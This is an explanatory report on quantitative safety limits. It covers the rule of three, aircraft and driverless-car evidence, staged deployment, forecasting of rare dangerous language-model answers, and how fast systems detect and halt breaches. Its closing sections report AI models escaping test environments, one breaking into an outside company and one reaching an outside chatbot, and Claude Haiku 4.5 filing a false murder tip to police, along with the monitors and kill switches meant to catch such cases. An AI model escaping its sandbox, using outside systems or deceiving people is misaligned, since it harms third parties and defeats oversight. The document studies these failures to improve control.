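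Taking more images per second would lower the calculated probability of missing a sign far more than the actual probability. With 24 images in the same 1.2 seconds and a rule of 12 hits, the formula gives a probability nearly 600 times lower than before. But each extra image would be almost identical to the one before it, and the faded sign would be just as faded in all 24. The component could therefore miss the sign in many images for the same reason, just as a shared cause can disable a valve and its backup together.

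Pai concedes that the images are correlated, so a network that keeps no memory of earlier images and always gives the same answer to the same input will make correlated errors. The paper responds that it uses the binomial formula only to set the requirements. Testers may not assume independence when they verify them, and must use realistic, correlated image sequences. One of the requirements is the original budget, that the system miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. A system that truly meets it on realistic sequences is within the budget, whatever the pattern of its errors.

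The defence is convincing for the limit per sign. Pai also argues that random misses lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so the figures derived from them are the minimum required and meet the budget "by construction". This argument is weaker, because if random misses lie between these extremes, clustered misses can be worse. The network in the rain example meets the 10 percent requirement but far exceeds the budget. The per-image rate is a useful target for the team that trains the network, but the buyer should accept or reject the system on the rate per sign.

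That makes the test much larger. By the same reasoning that gave 30,000 clean encounters for the linen cart, about 15,000 approaches to signs without a miss would be fair evidence that the system meets the budget. They would need to cover different signs, airports, weather and light in realistic proportions. Pai adds that the miss rate stays constant only while the mix of images does. A system tested at airports with new signs could fail more often once those signs have weathered a few winters, so the requirement must also state the conditions of use, which engineers call the operational design domain.

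### What current guidance asks for

Aviation regulators have traditionally set numerical limits on failure rates only for hardware. For software, they ask for a development assurance level, from A for software that could cause a catastrophe down to D for software with minor effects, which determines how rigorously the developer must specify, review and test the code. Pai departs from that practice by putting a network's errors into a fault tree, arguing that a network with known imperfections has a meaningful error frequency.

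EASA takes a similar view in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). Where a safety assessment needs numbers, developers should choose performance measures that give a conservative estimate of how often the component fails, add a margin for the difference between test results and real use, and then work out how later processing, such as a confirmation rule, changes the failure probability. EASA also asks them to find the operating conditions in which errors concentrate, which would expose the problem in the rain example, and to check that parts meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors. It acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more investigation. Pai complains that the guidance doesn't explain how to get from a safety objective to an error rate, and the sign detector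 is an attempt to supply that step.

For now, EASA will not accept learned components that include items at levels A or B. The level depends on what the aircraft does with the component's output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar sign detector that its developers first built to level D and then upgraded to level C. If that detector fed a system that steered the aircraft by itself, it could need level B or A, and EASA's restriction would rule it out. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown learned components compatible with conventional assurance only up to level C, and only for selected uses.

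The rules are still changing. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025) describes a planned second proposal to apply them to each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which write aviation standards, has been drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning.

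Carmakers work with three overlapping documents. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to AI. Under it, a manufacturer derives safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle, manages the training data as part of the safety work, and assembles the evidence into a structured argument. It sets no universal error rate. Pedestrian-detection researchers have published examples of performance limits, but Pai finds little in their work about how to derive such limits from safety objectives.

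In machinery and the process industries, the general standard is IEC 61508. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level, with a target failure rate that ranges from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 demands for equipment that acts only occasionally. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) sets out a sequence of options for AI that matches the approach of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on the subject:

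- Where possible, developers apply the existing safety standards, at least to the conventional parts of the system.
- Where they cannot, they identify the principles behind those standards and justify an equivalent way of meeting them.
- Where that also fails, they restrict the AI to tasks that do not affect safety, or put safeguards or human oversight around it.

A drafter can derive a numerical requirement more directly from EASA's approach than from ISO/PAS 8800 or ISO/IEC TR 5469, which are better suited to deciding what evidence to collect and whether to use a learned component at all.

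### Can anyone show that learned software meets a failure rate?

Many safety engineers doubt that a hazard budget can be turned into an error rate for a learned component. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compares the strictest target in IEC 61508, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 failures per demand, with the usual error rates of learned classifiers, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. It also points out that the standard's numerical targets are meant for random hardware faults, not software. It recommends replacing safety integrity levels, which come with a fixed list of measures, with an assurance case. This is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and states every assumption. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply a method of this kind to a system that uses AI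 to line an aircraft up with the runway.

Citing work from the early 1990s, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for any safety-critical software, and that learned networks are too opaque for other methods to provide the missing assurance. They would keep the safety function out of the AI. For instance, a car can use AI for smooth cruise control while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. If the AI behaves strangely, the radar and rules still prevent collisions, so the car is unreliable but not dangerous.

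Bensalem and colleagues reply that the failure rate is at least well defined. If every wrong answer counts equally and the test images match those in use, a network's error rate on new data equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Pai proves nearly the same result. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation as proof that quantitative limits can work for very complex systems, and reports no commercial crash attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, the aviation software standard. That record is a weak precedent for measured failure rates because, according to Pai, aviation assures its software through rigorous development and sets numerical limits only for hardware.

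The sign detector's network misses one image in ten, at the poor end of Adler and Klaes's range, yet with independent errors the system would miss only 5 signs in 100,000, within their strictest target. A high error rate per image therefore does not prove that a system will fail too often. The independence assumption is the weak point, but testers can avoid it by counting missed signs directly. This is feasible for a minor failure with a budget of 1 in 5,000. For a catastrophic failure with a limit of one in a billion per hour, it would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, so the sceptics are right about the most dangerous functions.

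The designer can also divide the budget among several safeguards. Pai's detector works alone, which Pai describes as the weakest arrangement. Suppose the aircraft also compared its satellite position with an airport map and raised an alert by simple rules, and that this second system missed one restricted area in 100, for reasons unrelated to the detector's misses. The detector could then miss one sign in 50 and the pair would still meet the budget of 2 × 10^-4. About 150 approaches without a miss, instead of 15,000, would be fair evidence that the detector met its requirement. A sign that is unreadable in every frame would matter much less, because the map does not depend on the light. It would still matter if workers had put the sign up that morning and it was not yet on the map.

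## Testing whether a limit is met

The linen cart must complete 30,000 encounters without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, and the sign detector must complete 15,000 approaches without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 5,000. In both cases the tester divides three by the limit. A short calculation shows where the three comes from and why some limits are far too low for any test to confirm.

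### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. After a clean run, the tester wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would have given a clean run less than 5 percent of the time:

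**e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln(20) ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n**

This value of p is the 95 percent confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test at that confidence level. After 500 runs without a failure, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6 percent.

The chance that a system meets its limit depends on how good the systems were before testing as well as on the test result, so the bound does not mean that this chance is 95 percent. Suppose suppliers offer 100 cart designs, of which 20 miss once in 100,000 encounters and 80 miss slightly more often than the limit of 1 in 10,000. About 15 of the 20 good designs and 4 of the 80 bad ones would complete 30,000 encounters without a miss, so roughly one in five designs that pass is over the limit.

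A bound also means little without its confidence level. With no failures, the bound is 4.6/n at 99 percent confidence and 0.7/n at 50 percent. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, reports that carmakers sometimes use 50 percent for vehicle components. At 95 percent, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three.

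### How much better than the limit a system must be

A cart exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing the 30,000-encounter test, which is what the hospital wants. But a cart that misses a third as often as the limit allows passes only 37 percent of the time, so the test rejects most of these carts even though they should enter service. The hospital can correct this by running a longer test that allows a few misses.

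| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the cart is 3 times better than the limit | Chance if it is 10 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 65% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 86% | Over 99% |

All four tests protect patients equally well, because a cart at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each one. The hospital must choose one test before it starts. If it plans for no misses, sees one at encounter 29,000 and then extends the test until the result looks acceptable, a bad cart has several chances to pass and the 5 percent figure no longer holds.

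The tester also needs a margin for faulty measurement. If the sensor that records the gap between cart and person detects only 80 percent of misses, n encounters with no recorded misses give a bound of 3/(0.8 × n). The hospital then needs 37,500 encounters instead of 30,000, plus a separate test to measure the sensor's detection rate.

### One in a billion

The limit for a catastrophic failure on an aircraft is 10^-9 per flight hour. By the same rule, testing against this limit takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. A test programme of 3,000 flight hours without such a failure gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 per hour, a million times higher than the limit.

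In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA engineers, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, made this argument about flight software. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that, as a result, engineers could not show convincingly that complex software was free of faults, and could not test it enough to show that the remaining faults would almost never cause a catastrophe.

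A backup program could greatly reduce the testing needed if it failed independently of the main one. Two programs that each fail about once in 32,000 hours would then fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and 95,000 hours without failure would be enough to test each one. But differently designed programs can fail on the same difficult input, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that engineers cannot simply assume independence. Measuring directly how often both programs fail together would again take 3 billion hours.

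A long record without failures justifies less confidence about the future than people expect. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without failure, the chance of t more failure-free hours is T/(T + t), so the chance of doubling the record is only one half. To be very confident that the system will run much longer without failure, the assessor has to rely partly on what engineers knew before the test, such as how they designed and checked the software.

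Aviation regulators avoid the problem by judging how rigorously developers built the software. According to Bishop and colleagues, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for evidence that the software was built well and for independent checks that include statistical testing. It can ask for statistical testing because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, and no single layer usually needs a failure rate as low as 10^-9.

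### How many miles a driverless car would need

Showing that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers is similarly hard, because deaths are so rare per mile driven. Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

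That is the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes much longer when the improvement is modest. For cars that kill 20 percent fewer people, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the test would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Over that distance human drivers would kill about 124 people and the cars about 99. Chance could easily move the cars' total by 10 in either direction, so a shorter test could not reliably show that the cars were safer.

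Limits on less severe harms are easier to test because those harms happen more often. Showing that a fleet matches the human rate for reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. For reported crashes, it would take 1.6 million miles without a reported crash.

The human rate is an estimate, and it changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and people report only some of their crashes and injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving. They recommended pilot programmes and regulations that officials would revise as evidence came in.

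### What 271 million driverless miles show

In 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026, nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for testing a limit on deaths.

The record does not meet their test because it includes a death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him, according to the Tucson news report *Data*. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. With one death, the 95 percent upper bound on the death rate is 4.7 divided by 271.3 million miles, or about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the national human rate of 1.09. That national rate is also a poor benchmark for a service that has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatal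 crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's benchmarks imply that human drivers covering the same miles in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had 3. Allowing for chance, the 95 percent upper bound on their expected number is about 8, still far below 58. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent.

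Part of that reduction comes from an adjustment to the human benchmark. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injuries to account for them. Without the adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower. The comparison for serious injuries does not include this adjustment.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, independently reached a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read each crash report and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68 percent below the human rate overall and 81 percent below it for injury crashes. In San Francisco the overall gap was 35 percent, and in Austin, where the sample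 was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method of reading reports unsustainable as fleets grow. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Critics quoted by Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly reflect the value of automatic braking. Waymo responds with an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference in claims. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also objects that combined statistics can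 hide unusual failures, a problem that more miles at the same average rate do not solve.

Together, the records support the claim that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they operate, but they do not yet support a claim about deaths. If the cars had half the death rate of human drivers, showing it by the RAND method would take about 1.1 billion miles of driving.

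### Letting early use earn later use

Waymo collected almost all of this evidence while carrying the public, so it had to expose people to the risk in order to measure it. Aircraft makers have long done the same. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that a successful aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its life, while flight tests before certification may provide only 1,000. It proposes that the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. Six clean months then help to justify the next six, with more aircraft.

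Bishop and colleagues worked out how much confidence each step can justify. Suppose engineers are 92 percent sure, before release, that their self-driving mining trucks have no fault that could cause an accident. The trucks then operate for a period without an accident. How much more can they operate while the chance of an accident stays below 5 percent?

The answer depends on how often a fault would show itself if there were one. A fault that acts often would almost certainly have caused an accident already, and a fault that acts extremely rarely will probably not cause one soon. The worst case lies between them. Let x be the chance that a faulty fleet would have got through the first period without an accident. For a second period five times as long, the chance of an accident is

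**0.08 × (x − x^6) / (0.92 + 0.08x)**

The top line is the chance that the trucks are faulty, survive the first period and then fail in the second. The bottom line is the chance of a clean first period, with or without a fault. The whole expression is largest when x is about 0.70, which gives

**0.08 × (0.70 − 0.118) / (0.92 + 0.056) ≈ 0.048**

So the chance of an accident is below 5 percent whatever the fault's true frequency. The method's main advantage is that the engineers don't have to guess that frequency. Their initial 92 percent confidence that the design has no fault also limits the total risk, because it leaves only an 8 percent chance of a fault that could cause an accident.

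The size of the step determines how sure the engineers must be at the start.

| Length of the next period, compared with clean operation so far | Initial confidence needed for a 95% chance of no accident | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as long | 95% | 99% |
| 5 times as long | 92% | 98% |
| Equally long | 82% | 96% |
| One-fifth as long | 50% | 86% |
| One twenty-fifth as long | 7% | 53% |

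The case for a step 100 times longer than the clean record rests almost entirely on initial confidence, while a step one twenty-fifth as long as the record needs very little. A developer with weak evidence can therefore still expand, but only slowly.

A growing fleet also uses up its permitted operation faster. Five trucks running for 24 months accumulate 120 truck-months, which justify another 600. Those 600 would last five trucks ten years, but only about 10 months if the mine adds 10 trucks a month. Bishop and colleagues found that adding 3 trucks a month for the first year, and 10 a month after that, keeps the horizon from falling below about 15 months. A limit on growth is therefore an exposure limit that a drafter can calculate.

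Cars on public roads are a harder case, because nobody seriously believes they have no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest an approximation for the first test fleet. They assume 80 percent confidence that the accident rate is at most 1 per 100 million kilometres, and accept a 10 percent chance of an accident in each step. Each step can then be three times as long as all the driving before it. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After those 13 car-months, the fleet can drive 39 more, or about four months for nine cars. The approximation works only while the permitted distance is short enough that a car meeting the assumed rate would almost certainly have no accident.

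The method depends on the initial confidence being justified, and past cases suggest it may not be. According to Bishop and colleagues, early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket, though both had passed expensive checks. Two years later, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) added the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the safety assessment made before operation may have been badly wrong.

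A small doubt about a claimed accident risk can greatly increase the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) considers a system with a claimed accident risk of 10^-7 per mission, where the assessor is 90 percent sure of the claim and thinks the risk might otherwise be 10^-2. The expected risk is 0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-2, or about 10^-3, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Bloomfield and Rushby think that testing learned components from the outside gives very low confidence. A developer who claims 92 percent confidence in such a component should have to explain where the figure comes from.

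The arithmetic also doesn't determine whether a 5 percent chance of an accident is tolerable. That risk may be tolerable for a truck in a closed mine where an accident would damage a fence, but it is much harder to justify to people who live near a test fleet.

### From a thousand prompts to a billion

Language models reach large numbers of users much faster than trucks do. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a billion queries will produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. Developers usually test with hundreds or thousands of queries. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 queries with no dangerous answers gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the rate, and a model at that rate would give 3 million dangerous answers in a billion queries. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million queries with no dangerous answers.

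In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each prompt will succeed, called its elicitation probability, rather than recording whether it did. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that the model refuses once may succeed on the five-hundredth try. Even when every prompt in a test fails, the estimates can show that some were much more likely to succeed than others.

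They found that the riskiest prompts follow a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 percent have at least a 10^-6 chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest 0.1 percent have at least a 10^-4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method extends this pattern, shrinking the exponent by another third for each tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 10^-2.7, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, using a result from the statistics of extreme values.

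The forecasts were tested on 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models that Anthropic released in 2024. Forecasts made from as few as 100 prompts were compared with what happened on up to 90,000 others. For the single riskiest prompt, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were off by far more than a factor of ten, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

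A developer should build a large margin, a factor of ten, into a safety limit. If it cannot tolerate any prompt that works more than once in 100 tries, it should act once the forecast reaches 1 in 1,000. Even with that margin, some forecasts will be dangerously low.

The researchers also forecast the total risk when each query gets one answer. This risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to get a dangerous answer, because small chances add up over many queries. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting one, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63 percent.

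Most of the study's tests measured the probability of one particular dangerous sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but misses the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time were correct about 75 percent of the time. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue that far, but they have not tested it.

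Mistakes in identifying dangerous answers are another source of error at this scale. A checker that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers would flag about a million of them in a billion queries, on top of the 1,000 real cases. If it also missed half of the dangerous answers, a developer would need 6 million clean queries, not 3 million, to support a claimed rate of one in a million.

### What breaks the inference

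Every calculation so far assumes that the test trials resemble later use. When they don't, the most common reason is that conditions have changed. Waymo's cities get little snow, so its record is weak evidence about driving in snow. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data*, although no Waymo car had been in a construction-related incident on a Phoenix freeway.

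Evidence collected before conditions change is still useful afterward, but less so. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a method for using such evidence when cars move to a new area. In its example, an assessor starts 80 percent sure that a car meets its target and has good reason to think the new area is no more dangerous than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, confidence is 84 percent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it to 90 percent, but more driving in the old area adds almost nothing. Testing in the new area helps more. If the assessor cannot defend the claim that the new area is no more dangerous, the old evidence adds no confidence.

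A software update raises the same question about the system itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for applying earlier evidence to an updated system, and these too require an argument that the new version is an improvement. Waymo's crash statistics combine all its software releases, because separate figures would contain too few crashes. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, detecting the change would take roughly 18 million miles of driving. Detecting a doubled rate of serious injuries would take about a billion. The combined record is therefore good evidence about Waymo's process for producing releases, but much weaker evidence about the current release. Waymo relies on separate checks before each release.

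Attackers break the assumption because they choose their inputs. A model that fails on one random prompt in a million gives little protection against someone who has found that prompt and can send it again. Attackers can also repeat a prompt that rarely works. If it works once in 1,000 tries, an attacker who sends it 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adjust their prompts to the model's replies.

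Developers deliberately search for failures when they evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use and can miss serious ones by looking in the wrong place. A search that finds no failures supports a claim only about attackers with similar skill, time and access, so a requirement should state how much effort the testers put in and should not convert the result into a rate per query.

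## Detecting a breach and reaching a safe state in time

A system that has passed its tests can still go over its limit in use, because every test leaves some chance of error and because conditions change. The action on breach then has to happen before the harm does. Engineers treat this as a time budget:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to act + margin ≤ time until harm**

Both sides measure time from the breach. The left side ends when the system reaches a safe state, where the hazard can no longer cause harm, such as when a robot has stopped. All the steps share the same time limit, so a faster brake cannot make up for a sensor that uses most of it. Each term should be a worst case, because with averages the response would exceed the limit in about half of all breaches.

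### Cars

ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard for faults, calls the time limit for detecting a fault and reaching a safe state the fault-tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The standard gives no universal figure, so manufacturers derive one for each hazard.

Suppose a faulty steering motor pulls a car sideways at 2 metres per second squared. The car is 1.8 metres wide and in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, so it has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. It crosses the line after

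**√(2 × 0.85 / 2) ≈ 0.9 seconds**

Cutting power to the motor after 0.8 seconds would meet that deadline but leave the driver too little time to correct the drift. By then the car is 0.2 metres from the line and moving towards it at 1.6 metres per second, so the driver has about an eighth of a second. If the power is cut after 0.3 seconds, the car has moved only 9 centimetres and the driver has about 1.3 seconds. The time limit for cutting the power must therefore leave the driver enough time to react, and the decision to cut it must be automatic.

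UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, allows more time for handing control back. The car asks the driver to take over and must step up the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop by itself, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

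The original regulation covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the maximum to 130. At 60 km/h a car travels 167 metres in the 10 seconds and another 35 while braking, or about 200 metres. At 130 km/h the total is about 520 metres. When a handover is foreseeable, for example at the end of a motorway, the car must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. An unexpected obstacle may leave only a second or two, so the regulation requires the car to brake on its own when a collision is imminent.

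### Robots that slow down as people approach

A robot without a fence can avoid contact by measuring how far away people are and stopping before they arrive. ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots turns the time budget into a distance. The robot must keep at least this far from a person:

**distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances**

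If the robot does not measure the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. The allowances cover errors in measuring position and how far an arm can reach in before the sensor detects it. The figures below assume allowances of 0.2 metres and a robot that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared.

| Robot's speed | Distance if it reacts in 0.1 seconds | Distance if it reacts in 0.5 seconds |
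|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 1.30 m | 2.34 m |
| 0.5 metres per second | 0.78 m | 1.62 m |
| 0.25 metres per second | 0.56 m | 1.30 m |

Slowing the robot as someone approaches lets that person come closer without forcing a full stop. With a slower sensor, the robot must slow down more. A robot that needs half a second to react must run at a quarter of the speed of one that reacts in a tenth of a second to be allowed as near.

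### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Software agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on computers, need the same budget. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can halt the output of any model job in its research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identifier, which the servers that run the models check with the central service before they produce anything. After a stop order the servers refuse the job's requests, whatever the job's own code does. The delay arises because servers hold each permission for a short time to cope with the traffic, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, and OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero. If the central service fails, the servers refuse every request.

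The 35 seconds cover only the last step of the time budget. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that they begin when the stop order arrives, and that OpenAI has not said how long it takes to get from the first sign of a problem to that order.

Suppose a job runs 10,000 agents that each take one action a second, or 350,000 actions in 35 seconds. Suppose also that once the job has gone wrong, one action in a million does real damage.

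| Time from breach to halt | Actions taken | Expected damaging actions |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (halt only) | 350,000 | 0.35 |
| 15 minutes to detect, then the halt | 9.4 million | 9 |
| 15 minutes to detect, 2.5 hours to decide, then the halt | 99 million | 99 |

Cutting the halt time to zero would hardly change the last two rows, and running fewer agents would help more. With 15 minutes of detection, a cap of about 1,070 agents would keep the expected number of damaging actions to one, for the same reason that a slower robot can work closer to people.

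The times in the last row resemble a real case. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, staff were confused about whether it should stop, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. The response lacked a rule, agreed beforehand, about who or what could order the stop based on that alert, and a faster off switch would have saved only seconds.

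OpenAI's training guidelines, published that same month, include such a rule. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, a high-priority alert should page someone on call and automatically pause the affected run. Pausing first and deciding afterwards removes the slowest step from the time needed to reach a safe state. This approach is suitable if a pause does little harm.

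Some evidence suggests that detection can be fast enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detection would have used less than 2 percent of the time available. But OpenAI built those monitors after the incident, so replaying it is an easier test than a new incident would be. Another escape might also leave minutes instead of 30 hours to respond.

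### The police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, posing as a person who might have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and shut down the testing process responsible. It told the police on 7 October, nine days after that (dates from AFP, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

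Detection took 72 of the 81 days, nearly 90 percent. The response came well after harm could have occurred, because a detective could have read the tip the next morning. The police site's spam filter prevented this harm by catching the tip, and Anthropic's monitoring played no part.

Part of the problem was that no rule defined submitting the false tip as a breach. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts or making purchases but did not rule out submitting forms. Even a fast monitor could have missed the tip if it checked only for violations of those instructions.

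Anthropic's cybersecurity tests followed a similar pattern. Anthropic found cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems, the earliest dating from April. The company began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day, but the earliest case had gone unnoticed for about three months. If nobody reads the records until a review, a breach continues until then, just as a hidden fault continues until the next scheduled check.

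An action that nobody can take back, such as sending a form, leaves no useful time between the breach and the harm, so the check has to come before the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a small model trained to recognise attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay only for behaviour the classifier recognises, and it might not have recognised sending an ordinary web form as an escape attempt.

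Some monitoring only raises an alert. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that in certain configurations of OpenAI's service for developers, a customer can receive alerts but the system does not stop the conversation. The response time then depends on how quickly the customer decides and acts, and a business that reads its alerts only on weekday mornings could take up to three days to see one.

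### Setting alarm levels below the limit

An alarm that goes off at the limit goes off too late, because the quantity keeps moving while people respond. The alarm level therefore needs an allowance for that movement:

**distance between alarm and limit = fastest likely change × time to respond + measurement error**

A person with diabetes who wants to keep their glucose above 54 mg/dL needs an alarm that leaves time for sugar to work, which takes roughly 15 minutes. If glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, the alarm must sound at 69 or higher, before any allowance for sensor error. If it is falling by 2, the alarm must sound at 84. But 84 is well inside the healthy range, so a device that always sounded there would wake people unnecessarily. A better device also measures the rate of fall and warns at 84 only when the drop is steep.

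For rare events, the alarm depends on a count of occurrences. The hospital withdraws its linen cart after a sixth miss in twelve months. A cart three times worse than its limit has only a 55 percent chance of reaching six misses in a year, but an 85 percent chance of reaching four. However, a cart exactly at the limit would also reach four in one year out of seven. The hospital could order an inspection after the fourth miss and keep withdrawal for the sixth, so that the more frequent alarm leads to the milder response. OSHA similarly requires employers to offer hearing tests and protectors from 85 dBA, which is half the noise dose its limit permits.

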